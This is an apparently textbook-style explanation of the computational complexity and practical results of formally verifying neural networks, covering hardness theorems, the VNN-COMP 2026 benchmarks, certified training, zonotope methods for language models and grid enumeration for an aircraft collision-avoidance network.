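NP-completeness alone does not establish that the cost is exponential. Even if no polynomial-time algorithm exists, the best algorithm's cost could grow only slightly faster than any polynomial. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption, rules this out. It states that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. Since the network above has one input per variable, the hypothesis implies that no verifier can decide every query with d inputs in 2^o(d) time, even for networks with one hidden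 layer and a size polynomial in d.

### How many patterns can occur

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but many of them may never occur. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches state where its pre-activation, a linear function of the network's input x, equals zero. If x has d dimensions, this happens on a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1 (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3). These hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and all inputs in a region produce the same first-layer pattern.

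The example network has two such lines, which produce the four regions in its table. A third neuron would raise the number of conceivable patterns to eight, but three lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions. The third line crosses each of the other two at most once, so they cut it into at most three pieces, each of which splits one existing region in two.

The same reasoning works in any dimension. Let r(N, d) be the largest number of regions that N hyperplanes can make in d dimensions. The last hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, which the other N − 1 hyperplanes cut into at most r(N − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece adds one region, so

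r(N, d) = r(N − 1, d) + r(N − 1, d − 1).

The solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, i) for i from 0 to d, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For fixed d, this sum grows roughly like N^d.

A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 300 neurons can produce at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns, out of 2^300 (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable ones. A computer could plausibly work through 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns, but the number is this small only because the network has few inputs. With 784 pixels as inputs and the same 300 neurons, d is larger than N, and the formula gives all 2^300 patterns.

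The limit is higher for deeper networks. Within each region of the first layer, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives a linear function of x, so its switching surface is flat there, but the surface can bend at the boundaries between regions. The second layer may therefore cut each region in a different way, and the limits for the layers multiply. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50. Each layer can cut a region into at most about 2.4 million parts, so the whole network has at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns. This is far below 2^300 but still far too many to enumerate.

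Deep networks can have many pieces even with a single input. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying t to its own output gives two peaks, and every further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten layers of two neurons give 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer can give at most 21.

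### Polynomial cost when the number of inputs is fixed

A small number of regions helps only if a verifier can find them without testing all 2^N patterns. Algorithms for hyperplane arrangements can do this by moving from region to region. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, presents a verifier based on one of these algorithms. In each region, the verifier solves one linear program per output inequality. For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, its total running time is polynomial in the number of neurons.

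They proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes a set of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The relevant hyperplanes are where two of the linear functions are equal. The order of the functions doesn't change within a region between hyperplanes, so the network outputs the same linear function throughout that region. M linear functions produce at most M(M − 1)/2 hyperplanes.

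Verifying a deep network by converting it to lattice form can still take exponential time. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that some deep networks contain exponentially many different linear functions, and the equivalent lattice network would have to store each of them. Verification would take polynomial time in the size of the lattice network, but that network would be exponentially larger than the original.

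Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that works directly on ordinary deep networks. It starts with the whole input space as one region. At each layer, it computes the linear formula for every neuron's input in each region, cuts the region along the resulting hyperplanes and discards any part that has no interior. After the last layer, it solves the linear programs for the remaining regions. For a network with input dimension d and L hidden layers of at most N neurons each, the running time is N^(L·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the query. This is polynomial if both L and d are fixed.

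### Whether the dimension can leave the exponent

An algorithm whose running time is a polynomial of degree L·d soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs, d, grows. A better algorithm might confine the effect of d to a separate factor, with a running time such as 2^d·s², where s is the length of the query. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. For ten inputs and a query of length 10,000, 2^d·s² is about 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10⁴⁰ for s^d.

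There was some reason to hope for such an algorithm, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found one for a related problem, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. In 2025 they and Hertrich posed the corresponding question about verification as an open problem.

Froese and colleagues then proved that the answer is almost certainly no. They studied one of the simplest properties, that a network's single output is not positive for any real input. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide this for all networks in time ρ(d)·s^o(d), for any function ρ. This holds for every fixed number of hidden layers, including one, even if all the biases are zero.

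We can't prove this with the 3-SAT network because it uses a separate input for every variable. Froese and colleagues needed to pack many choices into each input, and started from a problem about graphs. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every pair of chosen vertices is joined by an edge. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in time ρ(k)·v^o(k) for graphs with v vertices.

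The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input represents the chosen vertex. The construction has three steps:

1. Each vertex receives a whole number as its code. The codes come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum.
2. For each colour, the network adds a function of that colour's input that equals 1 at the code of every vertex of that colour. It falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 from each code.
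3. For each pair of colours, the network adds a function of the sum of their two inputs. It equals 1 where the sum belongs to two vertices joined by an edge, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

Three ReLUs are enough for each peak. Around a vertex with code a, for instance, the network computes

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1),

which is 1 at x = a and 0 from a distance of 1/8 onwards. Since all the sums of codes are different, each sum identifies one edge.

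There are k functions for the colours and k(k − 1)/2 for the pairs, so the output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2. It reaches this value if the graph contains the required set of vertices. Otherwise, at every input, at least one function is 0 and the output is at least 1 below this value. A graph with ten colours and 100 vertices of each colour becomes a network with ten inputs, even though there are 10²⁰ ways to choose one vertex of each colour.

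The gap of 1 means that the difficulty is not limited to properties that hold by a tiny margin. Here the output either reaches the maximum or stays at least 1 below it, so a verifier that only had to find the maximum to within 0.4 would still have to solve the graph problem. Froese and colleagues also show that approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is as hard as deciding whether that maximum is positive.

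The lower bound rules out an exponent that grows like the square root of d, but it doesn't rule out d/2. Whether an algorithm can reduce the exponent by a constant factor is still an open question. With ten inputs, even halving it would greatly reduce the computation.

More layers appear to make the problem harder. Complexity theorists group problems that seem not to be fixed-parameter tractable into a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on. Each class contains the one before it and is probably larger. For a network with L hidden layers, verification is at least as hard as every problem in W[L]. In networks with two or more hidden layers, the inputs can specify which variables of a logical formula are true, and the later layers can then evaluate the formula's alternating levels of "and" and "or".

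Verification is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. A single number can store many choices as its digits, and each layer can extract one digit and pass on the remainder. The network can therefore encode a hard problem by using depth to produce many pieces from one input, as in the example of the repeated peaks. Froese and colleagues also ruled out algorithms whose exponent grows only like L + d, so no algorithm can, in general, replace the product of depth and dimension in the running time of enumeration with their sum.

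### Sigmoid and tanh

These results depend on the ReLU being piecewise linear. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh, a rescaled sigmoid with values between −1 and 1, are smooth curves, so fixing a finite list of neuron states no longer reduces the network to a linear formula. For networks with these activations, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always reach the correct answer over the real numbers, however long it runs.

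The difficulty lies in the exponential function. A neuron's output h is the sigmoid of z exactly when

h·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1.

Answering a query about a sigmoid network therefore means deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a list of equations and inequalities that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparisons. He asked whether there is one like it for statements that also use the exponential function, and that question remains open. If such an algorithm exists, verifying sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable. Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz proved in 2023 that, conversely, an algorithm for verifying networks with a particular set of piecewise smooth activations would settle Tarski's question.

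For a bounded input region, the unsolved cases are rare. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. If the true maximum of y is below 2.5, input splitting eventually proves the property, as it does for ReLU networks. If the maximum is above 2.5, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. The verifier may run forever only if the maximum is exactly 2.5. α,β-CROWN applies branch and bound to sigmoid and tanh networks as well as ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. A network that runs in finite-precision arithmetic has finitely many possible inputs, so its properties are always decidable in principle, although deciding them can still take an enormous amount of computation.

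### What the theorems mean for trained networks

All these lower bounds describe how verification time grows for the hardest networks of each size, so they don't predict how long it takes to verify a particular network. The hard examples have weights chosen to encode a formula or a graph, and no theorem here shows that training produces similar weights.

There is also no theorem that training avoids such networks. Froese and colleagues could not identify a natural assumption that would guarantee few regions, and consider it unclear whether trained networks would satisfy one. Small weights and sparse connections are not enough, since the graph network has both.

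Verification time depends on the property as well as the network. A local robustness query restricts the inputs to a small region, where most neurons may be stable, meaning always active or always inactive. If only 20 neurons are unstable there, at most 2²⁰, or about a million, activation patterns can occur, even in an image network with 784 inputs and thousands of neurons. Increasing ε makes more neurons unstable, so the same network can be easy to verify at a small ε and intractable at a larger one.

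If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a sound and complete verifier that is fast on every ReLU network. Developers can accept "unknown" answers, accept that some queries will run out of time, or restrict the networks they verify. For example, they can use only input-convex networks, which have no negative weights after the first layer, so the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the greatest rate at which such a network's output can change, when the change in the input is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. Computing this rate is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. However, input-convex networks cannot represent non-convex functions.

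## What complete verifiers settle in practice

The theorems concern the hardest networks of each size. The best evidence about trained networks comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines that cost the same to rent, and Ladner and colleagues give the 2026 results for each benchmark.

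### The 2026 competition

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. Each ACAS Xu instance had 116 seconds, for example, while the 18 instances for VGG-16, a large image classifier, averaged 20 minutes each. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The other three used one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor.

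A tool scores ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and zero if it returns "unknown" or runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 2,679, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 2,637. No other tool solved more than 2,048.

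Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. That is encouraging, but the code that produces the proofs could still contain an error that the test instances did not trigger.

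The 94 per cent figure does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances and 91 per cent of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation but never splits, solved 1,551 instances. It solved 149 out of 150 on a malware-detection benchmark, so researchers can no longer learn much about branch and bound from that benchmark.

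Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed three sets of image-classification problems after removing the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. SuperSimple proved nothing on two of these sets and solved nothing on the third.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which used the same machines and scoring and which α,β-CROWN also won. But its main track had only 16 benchmarks, so the change in the number of solved instances does not measure progress. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to compare results from year to year.

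Competitors also see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools for them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, including some that had ranked in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition. He used 79 image classifiers, 100 images for each, and a distance of ε = 0.012 on pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. On ReLU networks for recognising digits, at least one of the three tools that use graphics processors solved 2,308 of 2,500 queries, but all three solved 948 of them. On ReLU networks for small photographs, the figures were 2,364 and 1,048. The tools often succeeded on different queries, so an engineer whose first verifier times out has good reason to try another.

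### Large networks that are easy and small ones that are hard

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 190 came from five benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers. The table lists its results on ten benchmarks in order of network size. "Inputs" means the number of input values that a property allows to vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
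|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
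| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the vision transformer instances unsolved, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The first layer combines each pixel only with its immediate neighbours, so changing one pixel leaves nearly all of that layer's neurons unchanged. Other properties allow every pixel to change, so the 18 proofs do not mean that VGG-16 is easy to verify in general.

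The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. Five tools solved all 32 instances.

Results on ACAS Xu, a fixed set of problems, show how much verifiers have improved. In 2017, checking the properties took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. PyRAT took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 instances.

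Even a good verifier can fail on a small network. The quadrotor benchmark tests whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable, and its network has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but PyRAT proved none of the 68 properties that hold.

### What makes an instance hard

A larger input region is harder to verify because it makes more neurons unstable. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when a robot's camera moves slightly. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and its images have 5,376 values, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances. These proofs do not cover the much larger movements a robot's camera makes in ordinary use.

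The number of unstable neurons can change even when the function and the property stay the same. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. A single ReLU that receives z is always active and outputs z unchanged. With t = 2, the right-hand side computes the same value using two unstable neurons. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the result can be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, although the true value is 2. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. PyRAT solved 94, and Bright, a newer tool from the University of Kent, solved 82.

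Loose bounds are the main obstacle to verifying transformers. Their attention operation, which computes how strongly each part of the input should influence the others, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic ignores any connection between those numbers. For example, if a and b each lie between −1 and 1, it puts a·b between −1 and 1, even if a and b are always equal and their product can't be negative. Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the verifier has to approximate its exponentials.

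The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision transformer benchmark, using narrow networks with only two or three layers and replacing the standard layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Each property allows every colour value to change by one step out of 255, and the verifier has 100 seconds.

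ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result needs independent confirmation, because the benchmark's designers removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, where α,β-CROWN solved 160.

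The competition also includes networks built with the 3-SAT construction from the NP-completeness proof. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables and converted them into networks. Four tools solved all 100, and α,β-CROWN typically took about a second or less. Random formulas of this size are also easy for ordinary SAT solvers, so these results are consistent with the theorem.

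### Networks trained to be verified

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's scores over a region around each training image and penalises the network when those bounds would allow a wrong label somewhere in that region. Its most common form uses interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds. In the two-neuron example, this method would penalise the interval bound of 4, not the true maximum of 2. It therefore favours networks on which simple bounds are tight.

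This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so some methods combine the interval penalty with an ordinary loss on altered images that an attack finds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with one of these methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer.

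| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

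Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks remained unsolved, or about 5 per cent. These tasks alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

Because of the unsolved tasks, we cannot tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network has the lower verified accuracy, but that measure counts every unsolved image as a failure. If every unsolved image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the other 72.62 per cent. A researcher who compared only verified accuracies could therefore reject the better network because it is harder to verify.

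The verifier left fewer tasks unsolved on the CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 than on those for 2/255, even though the input regions are much larger. This is probably because training with a larger ε forces the network to keep its bounds tight over a larger region. The 8/255 networks also misclassify more than 40 per cent of unaltered images, which leave the verifier nothing to prove.

Kaulen selected 60 of these tasks for the competition, 18 of which had timed out after 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. No other tool solved more than 20.

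### Transformers and language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector called an embedding. The number of possible texts is finite but enormous, so researchers usually verify a continuous region around the embeddings, using the same methods as for images.

The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model only to prepare the inputs. It builds on Casadio and colleagues' method for verifying systems that process text. One of its two datasets contains questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other contains medical queries. For each relevant sentence, the designers generated variants by changing characters or words, or having a language model rewrite it. A separate model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box containing all of a sentence's variants. R requires a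 small classifier with 128 hidden neurons to label every point in the box correctly.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of these instances and refuted 662 of them. However, a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers all the generated variants but not a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. It also says nothing about the model that produced the numbers.

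Verifying the language model itself is much harder. Several recent papers use zonotopes, a kind of region that *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as the set of all points

c + β1·g1 + … + βq·gq, with each βi between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and the vectors g1 to gq, called generators, determine the shape. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A non-linear layer requires an approximation, and each new error adds a generator.

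The input square of the two-neuron example is a zonotope with x1 = β1 and x2 = β2. The neurons receive β1 + β2 and β1 − β2. A standard zonotope approximation of the ReLU between −2 and 2 is z/2 + 1/2, with an error of at most 1/2 in either direction. This gives

y = β1 + 1 + (β3 + β4)/2,

where β3 and β4 represent the two errors. The terms in β2 cancel, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as the one from linear relaxation.

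*Language Models That Walk the Talk* uses this technique to certify that replacing words with synonyms will not change a language model's output in tests for bias and toxicity. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the CORA toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. The paper points out that verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

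*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for two whole language models. BERT-tiny is a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and chooses the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The method bounds how quickly the outputs can change anywhere in a small region around the embeddings. If these bounds guarantee that the leading token's score stays above the others throughout the region, the predicted token cannot change. Computing detailed bounds for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method does so only for a smaller set.

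The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 reduced the share to 40 per cent, and tests found no wrong certificates in 450 combinations of sample and radius. The tests suggest that a factor of 2 is large enough but do not prove it, so one cannot call the method strictly sound.

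The regions are also very small. A radius of 0.002 around an embedding would normally contain no other token, so the certificate covers small numerical changes to the embedding but not what happens when a user changes a word.

In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind NeuralSAT, propose an abstract domain for larger models, specifically GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that enclose the values a network can produce. A complete verifier would have to split the problem as well as enclose the outputs, and each split of a large transformer means recomputing bounds for many layers.

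### Properties that nobody can write down

A faster verifier would still need someone to specify the property it checks. An engineer can write a rule for ACAS Xu, but there is no agreed formula for "the answer is harmless". Whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine harms someone depends on who reads it, what else they take and what they do next, none of which appears in the network's input or output.

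Researchers therefore verify a substitute. In safeNLP, a box around some rewritten sentences stands in for "every way of asking whether this is a machine". Its designers suggest using a verified classifier to filter inputs before they reach a larger model. The proof would then cover only the filter's decisions for points in the box, not the larger model's answers.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, who also helped to develop Reluplex. They want an AI system to come with three things:

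- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Because the world model includes consequences, the specification can refer to harm outside the computer. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm. The authors argue that tests cannot cover everything a highly capable system might do, and that society should ask for the kind of quantitative safety evidence it expects in other high-risk fields. They do not require a proof about the system's weights, and one can instead check each plan or program the system proposes before anyone carries it out.

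Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only to the extent that the model is accurate. He thinks adequate models are out of reach for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require modeling its effects on the human body, which biologists are far from being able to do. Even with a perfect model, one would have to measure the state of the world in great detail before predicting anything.

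Supporters accept that a proof holds only relative to a model, but reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. It can include every outcome that might occur, much as a transition system includes every move a pilot might make. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that resembles a known pathogen, and proving that it follows this rule requires no model of the body. But the proof covers only resemblance to known pathogens, so a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them would still get through.

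Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time. He argues that a system able to build detailed models of the world and prove theorems about them may already be capable enough to be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work. One reason for optimism is that checking a proof is far easier than finding it, so an untrusted system could search for the proof and a small, well-tested program could check every step. That program could not check whether the world model is accurate or whether the specification captures what people mean by harm, so human experts would still have to review both.

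## Checking every input of a finite domain

When a property covers finitely many inputs, a verifier can run the network on each one and check the output, without analyzing the network's internals. Researchers call this enumeration or brute force. For a network that processes each input separately, it is also a simple form of model checking.

### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm is a short loop:

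1. Take the next input x in the domain for which P(x) is true.
2. Run the network to compute f(x).
3. If R(f(x)) is false, report x as a counterexample and stop.
4. If no inputs are left, report that the property holds.

Suppose x1 and x2 in the example network can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. There are 25 possible inputs, and the largest output is 2, which occurs at the five inputs with x1 = 1. This proves both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 2 on the finite domain. Input splitting could never settle y ≤ 2 on the continuous square, because the property holds with no margin. Enumeration needs no margin because it computes outputs instead of bounds. If enumeration continues after finding a violation, it also gives the exact number of violations.

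The total computation is the number of inputs multiplied by the computation for one run. A run of a feedforward network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the total. The loop needs little memory, and many machines can share the work because no run depends on another.

R can be any condition that a program can check, and the same loop works for any architecture, including sigmoid, attention and ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard give the example of continuous-depth models, which replace the sequence of layers with a differential equation. Extending most verifiers to a new architecture takes considerable work, but enumeration only needs a program that runs the network. If that program is the deployed one, the check includes its rounding errors, provided the hardware always gives the same output for the same input.

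Exhaustive checking scales poorly because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. With ten possible settings for each value, a network that takes five values has 100,000 possible inputs, and one that takes 20 has 10²⁰. When the property is true, the loop has to visit all of them. α,β-CROWN typically settled the competition's 3-SAT networks in about a second, but for one with 100 inputs, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false at a million per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

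### An aircraft network with rounded inputs

The rounding step that Jia and Rinard put in front of an aircraft network moves each input to the nearest value in the table that the network replaces. If q is the rounding function, the new network is

f^q(x) = f(q(x)).

The developers of the original ACAS Xu networks could not release their training data for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard instead adapted HorizontalCAS, an open-source system for the same task, and generated a table with five inputs:

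| Input | Values in the table |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 32, unevenly spaced from 0 to 56,000 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | 41, evenly spaced over a full circle |
| Heading of the intruder | 41, evenly spaced over a full circle |
| Speed of the own aircraft | 50, 100, 150 and 200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 50, 100, 150 and 200 feet per second |

The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Two networks were trained for the case where the previous advisory was "weak right" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in five seconds. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100.

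On a single processor core, evaluating every grid point took 0.384 seconds for the small network and 0.866 seconds for the large one. After that, a program can check any number of properties against the stored outputs. The large network has almost six times as many parameters but took only 2.3 times as long, probably because PyTorch, the software that ran both networks, handles larger matrices more efficiently.

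Jia and Rinard also timed a check of one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote. The property requires a "strong left" advisory when an intruder is nearby and slightly to one side, even though the previous advisory was "weak right". They counted 60 grid points that satisfy its input conditions. For comparison, they used several cores to run ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that analyses the network over continuous regions.

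| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration of 60 grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration of all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while the time to check the 60 points did not measurably change. Current verifiers are much faster than ReluVal, so the gap would be smaller today.

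The two methods also prove different statements. ReluVal proves the property for the original network f at every real input that satisfies P, while enumeration proves it for the rounded network f^q. The first statement does not imply the second, because rounding can move an input out of the region where P is true.

This happens with the property they tested. P allows angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the nearest grid value to −0.4 is −0.471, which lies outside that range. Jia and Rinard define the set to check as every grid point that some permitted input rounds to, which includes points at −0.471. Their count of 60 covers only grid points inside the region, while their definition gives at least 90. Checking the extra points takes almost no time, and the run over the full grid already includes them, but a proof from the 60 points alone would not cover permitted inputs that round to points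 outside the region.

### Between the grid points

A network with one input and three hidden neurons shows how a grid check can fail without the rounding step:

b(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.4).

The network's output b(x) is 0 up to x = 0.1, rises to 0.15 at x = 0.25, and falls back to 0 at x = 0.4. Suppose the property is b(x) ≤ 0.1 for every x between 0 and 1. The network outputs 0 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, so it satisfies the property at all three points but violates it everywhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

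A finer grid may not help. With a spacing of 0.1, the largest output on the grid is exactly 0.1, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.3, so the network still passes. A spacing of 0.05 reveals the violation at x = 0.25, but different weights could produce a peak narrow enough to fit between those points too. For any finite grid, three neurons are enough to build a network that passes at every grid point and fails somewhere else.

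Checking a grid of points can prove a claim about the whole continuous region, given a bound on how steep the function can be. The slope of b is always between −1 and 1. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so b can exceed its largest grid value by at most 0.05. This proves b(x) ≤ 0.15, which happens to be the exact maximum. For larger networks, the greatest slope is hard to compute, and a loose bound on it requires a much finer grid.

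Rounding also makes the grid check sufficient, by changing the function that the system computes. If the deployed program rounds x to 0, 0.5 or 1 before it evaluates b, the output is always 0, and three runs prove the property for every real x between 0 and 1. The proof applies to the deployed program only if that program rounds x in use as well as during the check.

Rounding removes the peak. This is an improvement if the peak was an accident of training, but it also means the network can no longer respond to inputs near 0.25, which is a problem if it needs to.

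For the aircraft networks, rounding makes no difference at the grid points, where the small network chose the same advisory as the table 96.87 per cent of the time and the large one 98.54 per cent. Between grid points, rounding makes the network's inputs slightly wrong. The 41 angles are nine degrees apart, so the angle to the intruder can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 7,000 feet, an error of 4.5 degrees puts the intruder about 550 feet from its true position. A hovering intruder is treated as flying at 50 feet per second, the lowest speed in the table.

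Jia and Rinard consider this accuracy acceptable because Julian and colleagues had simulated encounters in which the aircraft used the nearest entry in the lookup table, and found the advisories effective. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the simulations tested a lookup table, not the rounded networks. The rounding step added only about 2 per cent to the running time.

An engineer who needs more accuracy can use a finer grid than the table's and use the network to compute the scores. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs multiplies the number of grid points by 32. At the small network's speed, checking that grid would take about 12 seconds, and doubling again would raise the time to about six and a half minutes. If some inputs are strongly correlated, rounding them jointly can leave out combinations that never occur.

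### Which domains are small enough

The large aircraft network processed 0.99 million inputs per second on one core. The table shows how long enumeration would take at one million per second.

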